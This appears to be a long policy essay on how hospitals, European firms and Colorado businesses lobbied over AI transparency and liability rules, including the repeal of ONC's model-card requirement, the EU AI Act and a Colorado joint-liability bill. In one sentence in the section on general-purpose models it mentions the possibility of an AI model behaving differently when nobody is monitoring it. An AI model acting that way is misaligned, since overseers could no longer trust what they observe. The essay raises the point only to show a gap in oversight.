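The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health software. According to Healthcare Dive, certification is voluntary, but some federal and state programmes encourage or require certified products. The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products. Certification requires suppliers to provide information about their products even if no buyer asks, whereas the federal guidance for banks requires the buyer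 to ask for it.

In 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, lists the main ones: who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, adds unsuitable uses and whether the tool relied on particular demographic or social data. The description had to be in plain language, and the software could display it or link to it.

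Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including by watching for "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could still sell a mediocre sepsis alert if its card described the results correctly.

A small hospital with 25 sepsis cases a year cannot independently check the detection rate a vendor claims for a sepsis alert. It could at least learn from the model card where the vendor had tested the alert. If all the tests came from large city hospitals, a rural hospital might ask for more evidence or run the alert silently for a few months before relying on it.

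The cards had gaps, particularly for tools from outside companies. ONC decided not to require the software to show clearly when information about another company's tool was missing (Healthcare IT News, *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*).

### Why ONC wanted to drop them

ONC published its proposal, HTI-5, in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security, and revised another seven. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the criterion on decision support, which includes the model cards, as one to revise. The main change would have been to delete the cards and the risk management duties.

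ONC officials told an advisory committee that the cards put significant burdens on developers without definitive evidence of the expected benefits, Healthcare Dive reported. They also objected that companies outside the certification programme did not have to provide them. By October ONC had also said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, and that compliance discouraged investment.

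The complaint about uncertified rivals has some merit. If two companies sold the same score for predicting which patients will return to hospital, one inside certified record software and the other as a separate app, only the first had to maintain a model card. Extending the duty to both would also have removed the unfairness, but ONC cannot do that through a voluntary programme, because the second company can stay out.

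The finding about clinicians is much weaker evidence against the cards. Suppose a six-person committee reads a card before the hospital buys a sepsis alert, and the 1,000 doctors and nurses who later receive the alerts never open it. Fewer than 1% of potential readers would have used the card, but it would still have informed the purchase decision. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters made this point, naming hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams as the real readers.

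The cards had also been compulsory for only a year when ONC proposed to drop them, which was early to look for benefits. Hospitals often keep record software for much longer than a year, so few would have had a chance to use the cards in a major purchase.

ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) estimated that its changes to certification would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of 4,000 hours each. This estimate covers the whole proposal, so the model cards account for only part of the savings.

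### What the associations asked for

The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, asked ONC to keep the model cards. Hospitals had told the association that the cards were "one of the few examples of transparency standards" that helped them choose and introduce AI tools. The association described the cards as covering both predictive and generative AI, and argued that hospitals hesitate to adopt algorithms whose workings they cannot see.

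The letter did not answer ONC's strongest objection, that there was no public evidence the cards had led hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test tools on their own patients. The American Hospital Association passed on what hospitals had told it, but named no hospital that had rejected or changed a tool because of its card.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, more bluntly called the requirements "the only enforceable transparency baseline" for AI built into doctors' work, according to Healthcare Dive. Anders Gilberg of the Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices, objected more broadly to removing so many criteria. He warned that medical groups would have to do more of the compliance work and that products would vary more, especially those from new companies.

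Software makers, by contrast, had worried for years about how much work the AI disclosures required and how little time they had to do it, Healthcare IT News reported. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record (EHR) software, said it was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention model cards. The association also welcomed ONC's decision to drop some proposals it had raised concerns about, so software makers had not wanted everything in HTI-5 either.

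A large majority of the comments apparently sided with the providers (hospitals, doctors and others who deliver care) and opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites the final rule. But counting letters is a crude measure, because a letter on behalf of nearly 5,000 organisations counts the same as one from a single doctor. An agency also doesn't have to follow the majority, although it must consider the comments.

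Sending a letter also cost the associations little. They already had policy staff, and the hospitals' eight-page letter covered the whole proposal, not just the model cards. The letters therefore show that the associations wanted the cards, but not how much they would have spent to keep them.

### What survived

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria instead of the 34 proposed, revises seven and leaves 39 intact (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, wrote that ONC had "significantly scaled back" its plan, but the final rule still removes the model cards and the risk management duties. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, the date GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives for most of the rule.

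The hospitals' requests fared as follows:

| What the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All 13 privacy and security criteria | Kept |
| An older format for exchanging patient records | Kept for several more years |
| An exception that lets hospitals refuse outsiders' requests to modify records | Decision postponed |
| Model cards and risk management for predictive tools | Dropped |
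| Developers' tests of how software exchanges data in real settings | Cut back |

For the last row, Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that developers no longer have to file yearly testing plans and must report results for fewer functions.

Hospitals kept functions that were already built into their software but lost much of the evidence about how that software performs. The difference matters for AI because a hospital can check for itself whether a program requires a password, but not which patients' data a sepsis alert was trained on.

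### Why providers won on security and lost on the cards

According to Gayed, most commenters opposed removing the privacy and security criteria. Most apparently opposed removing the cards as well, so a difference in public support does not explain the result.

Cost may explain more of it. ONC estimated savings of $1.53 billion from the proposal and $1.55 billion from the final rule, even though the final rule removes 20 fewer criteria. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, but if they are comparable, the criteria that ONC decided to keep were costing developers almost nothing. That would make sense for the security criteria, since ONC had argued that the industry had already widely adopted these features. Developers have to revise a model card, by contrast, whenever they retrain the tool or get new results.

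Providers also had better evidence of harm from weak security than from badly documented algorithms. The American Hospital Association wrote that health data breaches had affected 259 million people in 2024, up from 27 million in 2020, and that one attack, on the payment company Change Healthcare, had exposed 190 million people's information. It had no comparable figures for patients harmed by badly documented algorithms. It wrote two paragraphs on the model cards and six on privacy and security.

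The postponed decision on modifying records suggests another possible reason. It concerned one of several proposed changes to the rules on "information blocking", which penalise companies and providers that obstruct the sharing of health data. Hospitals wanted ONC to leave the exception unchanged, and the EHR Association had also raised concerns about the information-blocking changes. ONC postponed them all. Providers seem to have succeeded where software makers agreed with them or had little to lose. This is only one rule, but it fits Olson's theory that the side with more at stake per member has the advantage.

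Politics probably mattered too. The Biden administration had introduced the cards, and its successor wanted to cut regulation. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC said it wanted to make room for products enabled by "super intelligence". It would have been hard to argue that weaker password protection served that goal.

Gayed, whose investment newsletter suggested Oracle as a stock idea in the same article, defends the outcome on the principle that government should require the security features that buyers cannot easily verify and let developers decide how to explain their AI. But buyers cannot easily verify a tool's training data either. ONC had heard that small and rural providers would struggle to get security features written into their contracts because they have little bargaining power, and a small hospital has no more of it when asking for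 a model card.

A better defence is that a hospital can refuse to buy a tool if the model card is missing and the vendor will not explain it, whereas patients cannot protect themselves from a security flaw that nobody has noticed. Refusing is less useful if no other vendor will explain its tool either, or if the tool comes bundled with record software that the hospital cannot afford to replace.

### What hospitals will have to do themselves

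Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase agreements and to require a new set with every model update. A large health system may well get this information, because developers have already collected it for existing tools and would find it awkward to refuse an important customer. Developers are less likely to have it for tools they release after December.

The total work could be large if every hospital had to ask separately. Suppose each of the American Hospital Association's roughly 5,000 members uses ten predictive tools and spends 20 hours a year per tool obtaining and checking the facts. That is 200 hours each, or a million hours in total, compared with the 1.4 million hours that developers were to save from the entire proposal. In practice, many small hospitals will not ask, which will save them time but leave them knowing less about their tools.

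Hospitals could benefit if developers passed on their savings. ONC expects that lower barriers will attract new competitors and give providers more choice, and the hospitals' association also hoped for lower prices. ONC's estimate of the developers' savings comes to $108.1 million a year. Even if developers passed all of it on to the association's members, each would save about $21,600. At $75 an hour, the 200 hours of checking would use up $15,000 of that. Doctors' practices also buy certified software, so the hospitals' share would be smaller.

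Other federal rules fill only part of the gap. ONC said algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review. The discrimination rule mainly applies to hospitals and others that receive federal health funding. A hospital may therefore have to look for bias in a tool without any federal right to see how the vendor built it.

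A Medicare pilot gives some idea of what buyers can learn by keeping records. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, hired six companies to use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of them over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

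Part of the companies' pay came from the savings on denied treatment. A model card would have included a field for the tool's funder, but the cards never applied to this pilot. The public learned about the problems only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

### Lighter duties for hospitals, heavier ones for vendors

In the same letter, the American Hospital Association urged the government to repeal penalties on hospitals that engage in information blocking, so hospitals did not defend the cards out of a general liking for regulation. A penalized hospital can lose three quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates. For a hospital that receives $100 million a year from Medicare and was due a 3% increase, that is $2.25 million.

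Its defence of the exception on modifying records also concerned liability. Without the exception, it argued, outsiders could add information to a patient's record without the hospital's knowledge, and the hospital might be held liable for entries its staff had never checked. A hospital that relies on a vendor's undocumented sepsis alert could make a similar complaint.

Providers have also asked for help. In June 2026 the health department summarised the responses to its request for information on AI. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the sector wanted help with introducing and governing AI and with evaluating tools. Government evaluation would spare hospitals some work, but taxpayers rather than developers might pay for it.

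Provider groups went further in October, after the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The American Hospital Association replied on 19 October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). This is close to Calabresi's argument that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

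It is among the clearest examples of business customers asking government to put more responsibility on developers, but it does not settle who would compensate an injured patient. The FDA can require a manufacturer to test a device and report failures, but courts decide malpractice claims. A patient could still sue a doctor who followed the device's wrong recommendation, even if the manufacturer had neglected its duties to the FDA. Providers would gain more protection if courts treated that neglect as a reason to shift the damages to the manufacturer.

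The dispute over the cards meets most of the test for a political constituency, because several associations with similar interests publicly asked for a compulsory duty that their suppliers found burdensome. But like UCITA's opponents, they were defending existing law rather than seeking a new duty. Their task was harder than that of UCITA's opponents, because they had to stop ONC, which had already decided what it wanted to do and could proceed without anyone's vote.

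### From sepsis alerts to general-purpose models

The cards mostly described tools that predict one thing, and makers of health-record software had to produce them. The cards might still have put some indirect pressure on AI labs. If a software maker had built a treatment adviser on a lab's general-purpose model, its card would probably have had to describe the training data, and only the lab could have supplied that information. Now that the cards are gone, the software maker has one less reason to ask the lab for it.

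The system cards that Anthropic wants to make compulsory would not replace the model cards covered by the federal rule. System cards focus on catastrophic risks, so a hospital would still not learn from them how often a particular sepsis alert misses a case or whether its vendor had tested it on elderly patients.

The hospitals' cards also would not have helped much with alignment. Monitoring for drift can show that a tool has become less accurate, and a description of unsuitable uses can keep a hospital from relying on a model where it is likely to fail. Neither requires a developer to test whether a model behaves differently when nobody is monitoring it. A lab could have supplied all 31 facts about a diagnostic assistant without testing whether the same model would help someone attack a hospital's network.

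## Case study: European business users and the EU AI Act

While American hospitals were defending information about narrow tools such as sepsis alerts, European businesses argued about general-purpose models, and about whether legal duties should fall on the companies that develop them or the firms that build on them. An association of small software firms asked for compulsory outside checks on the largest models. Many of Europe's best-known industrial companies, which also buy AI from others, wanted lighter rules.

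### A gap in the first draft

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act based most duties on a system's intended use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, so the company selling it would have to check the training data, document the software, manage its risks and show that it was accurate. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the proposal effectively exempted its developer from several requirements. Researchers complained about this in a policy brief that the Mozilla Foundation publicised.

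If a small firm built a screening tool on a lab's model, the Act's duties would fall on the firm, including some it could not perform. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* lists the problems article by article. A small firm cannot see the model's training data, document the model fully or build accuracy into it. It also cannot guarantee that the developer managed risks properly, so it would depend entirely on the developer's "good faith". The alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized IT businesses, wanted developers of the most advanced models to make those models conform to EU rules as far as possible before selling them.

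The alliance said that large technology companies wanted the Act to exclude general-purpose AI altogether. It also repeated a complaint from three members of the European Parliament that such companies were using shell organisations to pose as representatives of small business. The alliance was competing with those organisations for lawmakers' attention, so it stood to gain from the accusation. But if the accusation was accurate, lawmakers could not assume that a letter on behalf of small firms reflected what those firms wanted.

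### What large companies signed in June 2023

By June 2023 the European Parliament had voted to impose duties on all large models that others adapt, then called "foundation models", regardless of their eventual use. Fortune (2023) reported that on 30 June more than 150 executives protested in an open letter.

The heads of Siemens, Renault, Carrefour, Danone and Deutsche Telekom signed the letter, *Artificial Intelligence*. So did senior figures from the banks Berenberg and Oddo BHF, and the chairman of Munich Re, the reinsurer that now sells AI cover. Most of these companies were likely to use other companies' models. But the signatories also included the three founders of Mistral, a French AI developer, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

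They objected to "disproportionate liability risks" for companies that develop or implement foundation models, and predicted that investors would take their money elsewhere. Yet they accepted that a duty of care in developing models, and safety testing before release, "must be enforced". They wanted the law to state broad principles and a body of experts to work out the details in consultation with business.

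The letter therefore suggests that large deployers trusted an expert body more than Parliament to write the requirements. It is poor evidence that they opposed testing. But a company commits itself to little by supporting safety tests in principle before anyone has decided which tests to require and who will pay for them.

### The dispute over self-regulation

In November 2023, as negotiations on the Act neared their end, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through pledges and codes of conduct, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023).

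Thirty-three associations from Europe's digital industry, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, backed lighter rules in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They supported limiting the duties on foundation models to transparency, and rejected a special category for "very capable" models, arguing that nobody could measure such capability. They also wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities among themselves. The lab would usually decide that division for small firms that accept its standard terms.

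The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replied in early December with *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. The alliance welcomed lighter rules for start-ups and medium-sized developers but wanted a third-party conformity assessment for very large models, in which an outside body checks a product against legal requirements, as already happens with many medical devices. Without it, the alliance argued, the large developers would shift the work of compliance to their customers.

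The alliance proposed to identify very large models by their computing power, number of users and number of business users. Its president, Oliver Grün, wanted the law to regulate underlying models only "if they dominate the market". The alliance did not specify what the outside assessors should test for. It referred to risks to fundamental rights and safety, which could cover anything from bias in a screening tool to assistance with a chemical weapon.

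Even so, these business customers demanded a compulsory check on general-purpose models, which went well beyond what the three governments or DIGITALEUROPE would accept. The bankers' requests for oversight of suppliers were much vaguer.

### Why firms in similar positions disagreed

The two sides were partly responding to different proposals. The executives who signed the June letter opposed a text that covered every foundation model, including any that Mistral might release. The alliance would have exempted smaller developers, so a company could have supported both positions without contradicting itself.

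The cost of compliance does not explain the split very well. DIGITALEUROPE cited Commission data suggesting that a firm of 50 people could pay well over €300,000 to bring one AI-enabled product to market under the Act, and used the figure to argue for lighter rules. Suppose half of that sum, €150,000, would go on testing and documenting a model that the firm did not train. If 200 firms built on the same model, they would spend €30 million on largely the same work. Each firm would save up to €150,000 if the law made the developer do the work, but it would save the same amount if the law required nobody to do it. If the model failed, however, a firm whose supplier had passed an outside assessment could show that assessment to a regulator. With only a pledge from its supplier, the firm might have to defend a model it had never been able to examine.

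Bargaining power probably matters more. Siemens has lawyers and engineers who can negotiate with a lab. It also develops its own AI, so duties on developers could fall on it too. A ten-person firm in Lisbon has to accept the lab's terms, and a rule that applies only above a high threshold would not cover it.

Both sides also appealed to Europe's technological independence. The executives feared that strict rules would stop European companies from developing competitive models. The alliance pointed out that the leading developers were not European, so a duty on them would do little harm to Europe, while a duty on their customers would hurt European firms. A threshold that applied mostly to American companies suited the alliance's members both commercially and legally.

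### What the Act gives business users

Lawmakers reached a deal in December 2023, and the EU published the Act in July 2024. The alliance got much of what it wanted, but not the outside assessment.

| The alliance's request | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Documentation and information duties, with some relief for open models |
| A threshold based on computing power and numbers of users | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations; the Commission may also consider user numbers |
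| Outside conformity assessment of very large models | No such requirement; developers must assess and reduce serious risks themselves |
| No regulation of smaller models | Basic duties for models of all sizes |

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give information about it to companies that build the model into their own systems. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares this information to a model card, which the software firm uses to assess risks and write its own documentation. Article 53 would give the firm in Lisbon a legal claim to some of the information it needed.

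An employer that buys the finished screening tool has no such claim against the lab. It receives the software firm's instructions and has its own duties, such as arranging human oversight and keeping the system's logs for at least six months. If the lab's information is poor, the software firm's instructions will probably be poor too, and the employer may not be able to tell.

Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, if the deployer puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). For example, if a bank buys an assistant for answering customers' questions and then uses it to decide who may borrow, the bank becomes responsible for compliance because it has changed the system's purpose.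 The original supplier must cooperate with the bank, for instance by providing information and technical access.

But the supplier does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms may be enough. The bank must then find a willing supplier or give up the plan.

Another paragraph of Article 25, which has no such exception, requires a company that makes a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information, access and help it needs to comply. This helps a small firm that a lab might otherwise ignore, although the Act does not specify who pays if the information turns out to be wrong. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with some suppliers.

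The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, makes developers' duties more specific and includes a standard form for documenting a model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that following the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that following formal EU standards would, and that the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

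During drafting, eight lobby groups from the digital sector complained that the code would add requirements the Act did not contain (Stieffatre, in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*). This is weak evidence of what software firms wanted from the code, since those that need information from labs might well have welcomed some extra requirements. It is even weaker evidence of what banks or retailers wanted.

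### The liability directive that few businesses defended

The AI Act sets duties for companies but does not provide compensation for people they harm. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law for that purpose, the AI Liability Directive. An injured person would still have had to show that someone was at fault. But a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could have presumed that the fault led to the AI output that caused the harm, unless the company proved otherwise (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*).

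This would have helped a rejected job applicant sue both the developer of a screening tool and the employer that used it. Deployers had another reason for caution, because in 2020 Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, a group that could include deployers.

Insurers asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal in October 2024 (Insurance Europe (2024)). In a longer paper in January 2025, Insurance Europe argued that vague rules on evidence would increase litigation, deter insurers from offering cover and raise premiums. It also opposed compulsory insurance for AI, saying that insurers lacked the data to price such varied risks.

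The insurers' main argument was that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered AI and should have time to work. But in October 2023, while that directive was still under negotiation, they had joined BusinessEurope and other industry groups in urging lawmakers to rethink it (Insurance Europe's *Product Liability Directive* (2023)). A group can reasonably oppose a law and later oppose adding another on top of it, but the sequence suggests that insurers wanted less liability in general and had no particular wish to move it from deployers to developers.

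Twelve associations followed in January 2025 with a joint statement calling for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive on behalf of companies "developing and using" AI (MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025)). The software association BSA (2025) joined the call, as did Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers (*Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025)). According to MedTech Europe's summary, the associations warned that the directive could severely disrupt current liability practices, which they considered crucial for managing responsibilities.

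Contracts now often cap what a deployer can recover at a year's fees. A large device maker may be content with that, because it can negotiate with its suppliers and impose terms on its own customers. In America, healthcare provider groups have asked regulators to make device makers responsible for generative AI. MedTech Europe represents device makers, so its opposition does not show that European hospitals agreed.

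The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The protests came from consumer and civil society groups. BEUC, Mozilla and others warned of gaps in the law and called for a "fairer, simpler path to compensation" (Euronews (2025)). They asked the Commission to start work on new rules immediately (CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025)).

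The best argument for why small businesses should have defended the directive came from an adviser to Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal. The adviser argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that small firms face disproportionate claims because large technology companies pass risk down the supply chain. The proposed remedy was joint and several liability for everyone in the chain.

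Joint liability could also hurt small firms. The software firm in Lisbon might have to pay a whole claim and then recover the lab's share, which their contract might cap. For joint liability to protect small firms, the law would also have to override such caps.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was more cautious about liability than about testing. Its *Focus Group AI* called a harmonised legal framework essential for avoiding different rules in each country, but a firm can want uniform rules without wanting strict ones.

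### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mistral, called for a two-year pause to the AI Act itself. As in 2023, large deployers and a developer made the same request.

That November, the European Commission proposed a package of changes, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It had received 513 responses to a call for evidence on its wider plans for digital rules, and 106 from a separate panel of small firms. It reported broad agreement that some rules should be simpler to apply, but its summary does not separate developers from deployers. The Commission estimated that the AI changes could save businesses, governments and the public between €297 million and €433 million.

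The European Union adopted the final version on 8 July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The official reason is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This was at least partly true, since only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

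Lawmakers also strengthened Article 25, which the Commission had not proposed to change. Its paragraph on written agreements now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. When a deployer takes over responsibility for a high-risk system, the original supplier's help must now include, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". American banks ask their suppliers for similar information, often without a law that requires the suppliers to provide it.

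However, Article 25 belongs to the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a lab's model has sixteen more months to comply, but must wait equally long for its legal right to the lab's help. Lawmakers also kept the exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act excessive, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. A small software firm could make nearly the opposite complaint, that the new wording on suppliers is a real improvement but the firm cannot use it yet.

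### What the Product Liability Directive will cover

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Its strict liability covers software and AI, including defects introduced by updates. Insurance Europe expects more and larger claims.

Only individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data.

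Suppose a manufacturer builds a lab's model into an oven, and a faulty update to the model makes the oven switch itself on at night, starting a fire that injures a family and destroys their kitchen. The family claims €200,000. They must prove that the oven was defective and caused the fire, though courts can ease that burden when the technical evidence is very complex. They need not prove that anyone was careless.

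If the model was a defective component, the directive makes the manufacturer and the lab jointly and severally liable, so the family can claim the whole sum from either.

A manufacturer that has paid the family can then seek a contribution from the lab under national law. The directive expressly allows small software companies to agree with a manufacturer that it will not seek a contribution from them. It has no such provision for large labs, so a large lab that relied on a liability cap in its contract would have to argue that national law allows the cap. Companies that build AI into goods therefore have a better chance than banks or retailers of recovering some of their losses from a developer.

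The manufacturer might also spend €5 million on recalling its ovens and lose sales for a year. The directive does not cover these losses, so the manufacturer has to rely on its contract with the lab, subject to the cap. A restaurant that owned the same oven could not use the directive to claim for its burnt kitchen, although a cook hurt in the fire could claim for her injuries.

The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, which worry banks and retailers most. A borrower misled about a repayment charge has no claim under it against the developer, so a bank that compensates her cannot use the directive to recover the money. A retailer that honours discounts its AI assistant invented could not claim under the directive even if it covered such losses, because companies cannot bring claims under it.

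## Case study: liability in Colorado's AI law

European law does little to help a deployer recover a purely financial loss from a developer. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature considered a rule that would have helped deployers recover one such loss, the damages an employer owes when its hiring software discriminates. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which represents many of the state's employers, opposed the rule.

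The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It also required developers to document these systems for their customers, and deployers to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

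Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and an attempt to amend it in spring 2025 failed. He then put the law on the agenda of a special session that August, about six months before it was due to take effect. According to an Axios analysis that Simon quotes in *Colorado's AI Act*, more than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape a replacement. Some, including Amazon and major health care companies, hired more than one. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader in the state Senate, sponsored both the original law and the replacement.

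### The joint liability clause

Rodriguez's bill would have made the developer and the deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated. The committee's version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), gave the developer a defence if it could show that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. The developer also had to show either that it could not have foreseen the misuse or that its documentation had ruled it out.

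On Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez proposed a version without that defence. As reported in The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, the developer would share liability if any one of these conditions held:

- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- The deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate.
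- The deployer did not materially alter the output with data that reflected its own judgement.

A business that had paid more than its share could recover the rest from the other, and a court would set the percentages.

Suppose a retailer in Denver screens job applicants with a tool it bought and left on its default settings. The tool ranks a 58-year-old applicant near the bottom because of her age, the retailer rejects her, and a court awards her $300,000. This case meets all three conditions because the vendor advertised the tool for screening applicants, the vendor could anticipate that a retailer would reject people with low rankings, and the retailer did nothing to change the ranking.

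The vendor would have had trouble escaping liability even if the retailer had trained the tool on its own managers' past hiring decisions. That training might count as altering the output, but the retailer would still have used the tool for its advertised purpose, and one condition was enough to hold the vendor liable.

The clause could also have imposed liability on a vendor with a much better excuse. Suppose the retailer takes software sold for detecting annoyance in customers' phone calls and uses it to rank recorded job interviews. The vendor neither advertised nor expected this use, but it shares liability because the retailer has not altered the output. Rodriguez said a developer could still avoid joint liability by proving it had done nothing wrong. Developers still had a fair complaint about the wording, because the earlier version had clearly protected a vendor that ruled out such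 a use and took reasonable steps to stop it.

### What the retailer would have paid

If the court finds the vendor of the screening tool 70% at fault and the retailer 30%, the retailer's final cost depends on the liability rule and on whether the vendor can pay.

| Rule | Retailer's cost if the vendor can pay | Retailer's cost if the vendor is bankrupt | Applicant receives if the vendor is bankrupt |
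|---|---|---|---|
| Only the employer is liable | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Fault allocation | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

For any given claim, joint liability costs the retailer no more than being the only defendant, and usually much less.

The retailer's contract with the vendor could have left the retailer worse off than the second row shows. If the applicant collected everything from the retailer, the vendor might have argued that a liability cap limited what it owed the retailer. If that argument succeeded, a retailer that paid $40,000 a year for the tool, with a cap at one year's fees, could have recovered only $40,000 of the vendor's $210,000 share. An indemnity as broad as the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement could have been worse for the retailer, which might have had to reimburse the vendor for whatever the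 vendor paid. The committee's bill did not restrict either kind of term.

### Why the Chamber opposed the clause

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *ACTION ALERT* (2025) warned members that a developer or deployer only 5% at fault could have to pay 100% of the damages. For example, a retailer 5% at fault for $300,000 in damages would owe $15,000 if damages were allocated by fault. Under joint liability, it might have to pay the full $300,000 and then pursue the vendor for $285,000, which a small vendor might not have.

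But in the alert, the Chamber defended existing law, under which employers answer for discrimination in hiring, and objected that the change would "wrongly impose liability on developers". It did not ask for fault allocation. Existing law is the most expensive rule in the table for an employer. The Chamber was therefore warning deployers about the cost of joint liability while defending a rule that could leave them to pay all the damages.

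The Chamber negotiated in a coalition with two technology groups, the Colorado Technology Association and TechNet, which may partly explain its position. The coalition argued that developers do not make hiring decisions and cannot see enough of a customer's data to know whether a decision is discriminatory. It also feared that employers would outsource discriminatory decisions to software vendors. The right to recover money from the other party would have limited that danger, because a careless employer would still have owed its own share.

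Rachel Beck of the Chamber's foundation gave a more balanced account at the committee hearing. She said developers and deployers both wanted to be responsible for the parts they control. A developer cannot control how customers customise its system, and a deployer does not build the underlying framework. Her position is much closer to fault allocation than to the alert.

At the same hearing, Rodriguez asked Adams Price, chair of the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if a customer used its AI unmodified and as intended, and it caused harm. Price replied that "someone should have liability" but that he did not think both parties should. He added that a developer has no relationship with the consumer, which suggests he would hold the deployer liable.

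### Who had agreed to the deal

Top Democrats told colleagues on Sunday night that they had the framework of an agreement, but by Monday it was falling apart, mainly over liability. Rodriguez said on the Senate floor that "business, consumer protection advocates, labor and educators came together", but that "big tech" disliked the liability (The Colorado Sun, 2025). If he was right, Colorado's deployers had accepted developer liability, and only their suppliers had refused it.

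He was right about labour and consumer groups. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses at the hearing on 21 August, when the bill already contained joint liability but not the three conditions. The 26 supporters came from unions, advocacy groups and research groups, or spoke for themselves. None is listed as representing a company or a business association.

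Educators' position is less clear. Two witnesses for the Colorado Association of School Executives asked for amendments, as did the Chamber and both technology groups. The school executives may have been won over by Sunday, after Rodriguez dropped a requirement that deployers list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced each adverse decision. Schools use AI to make decisions about people, so this would have been a real concession to them.

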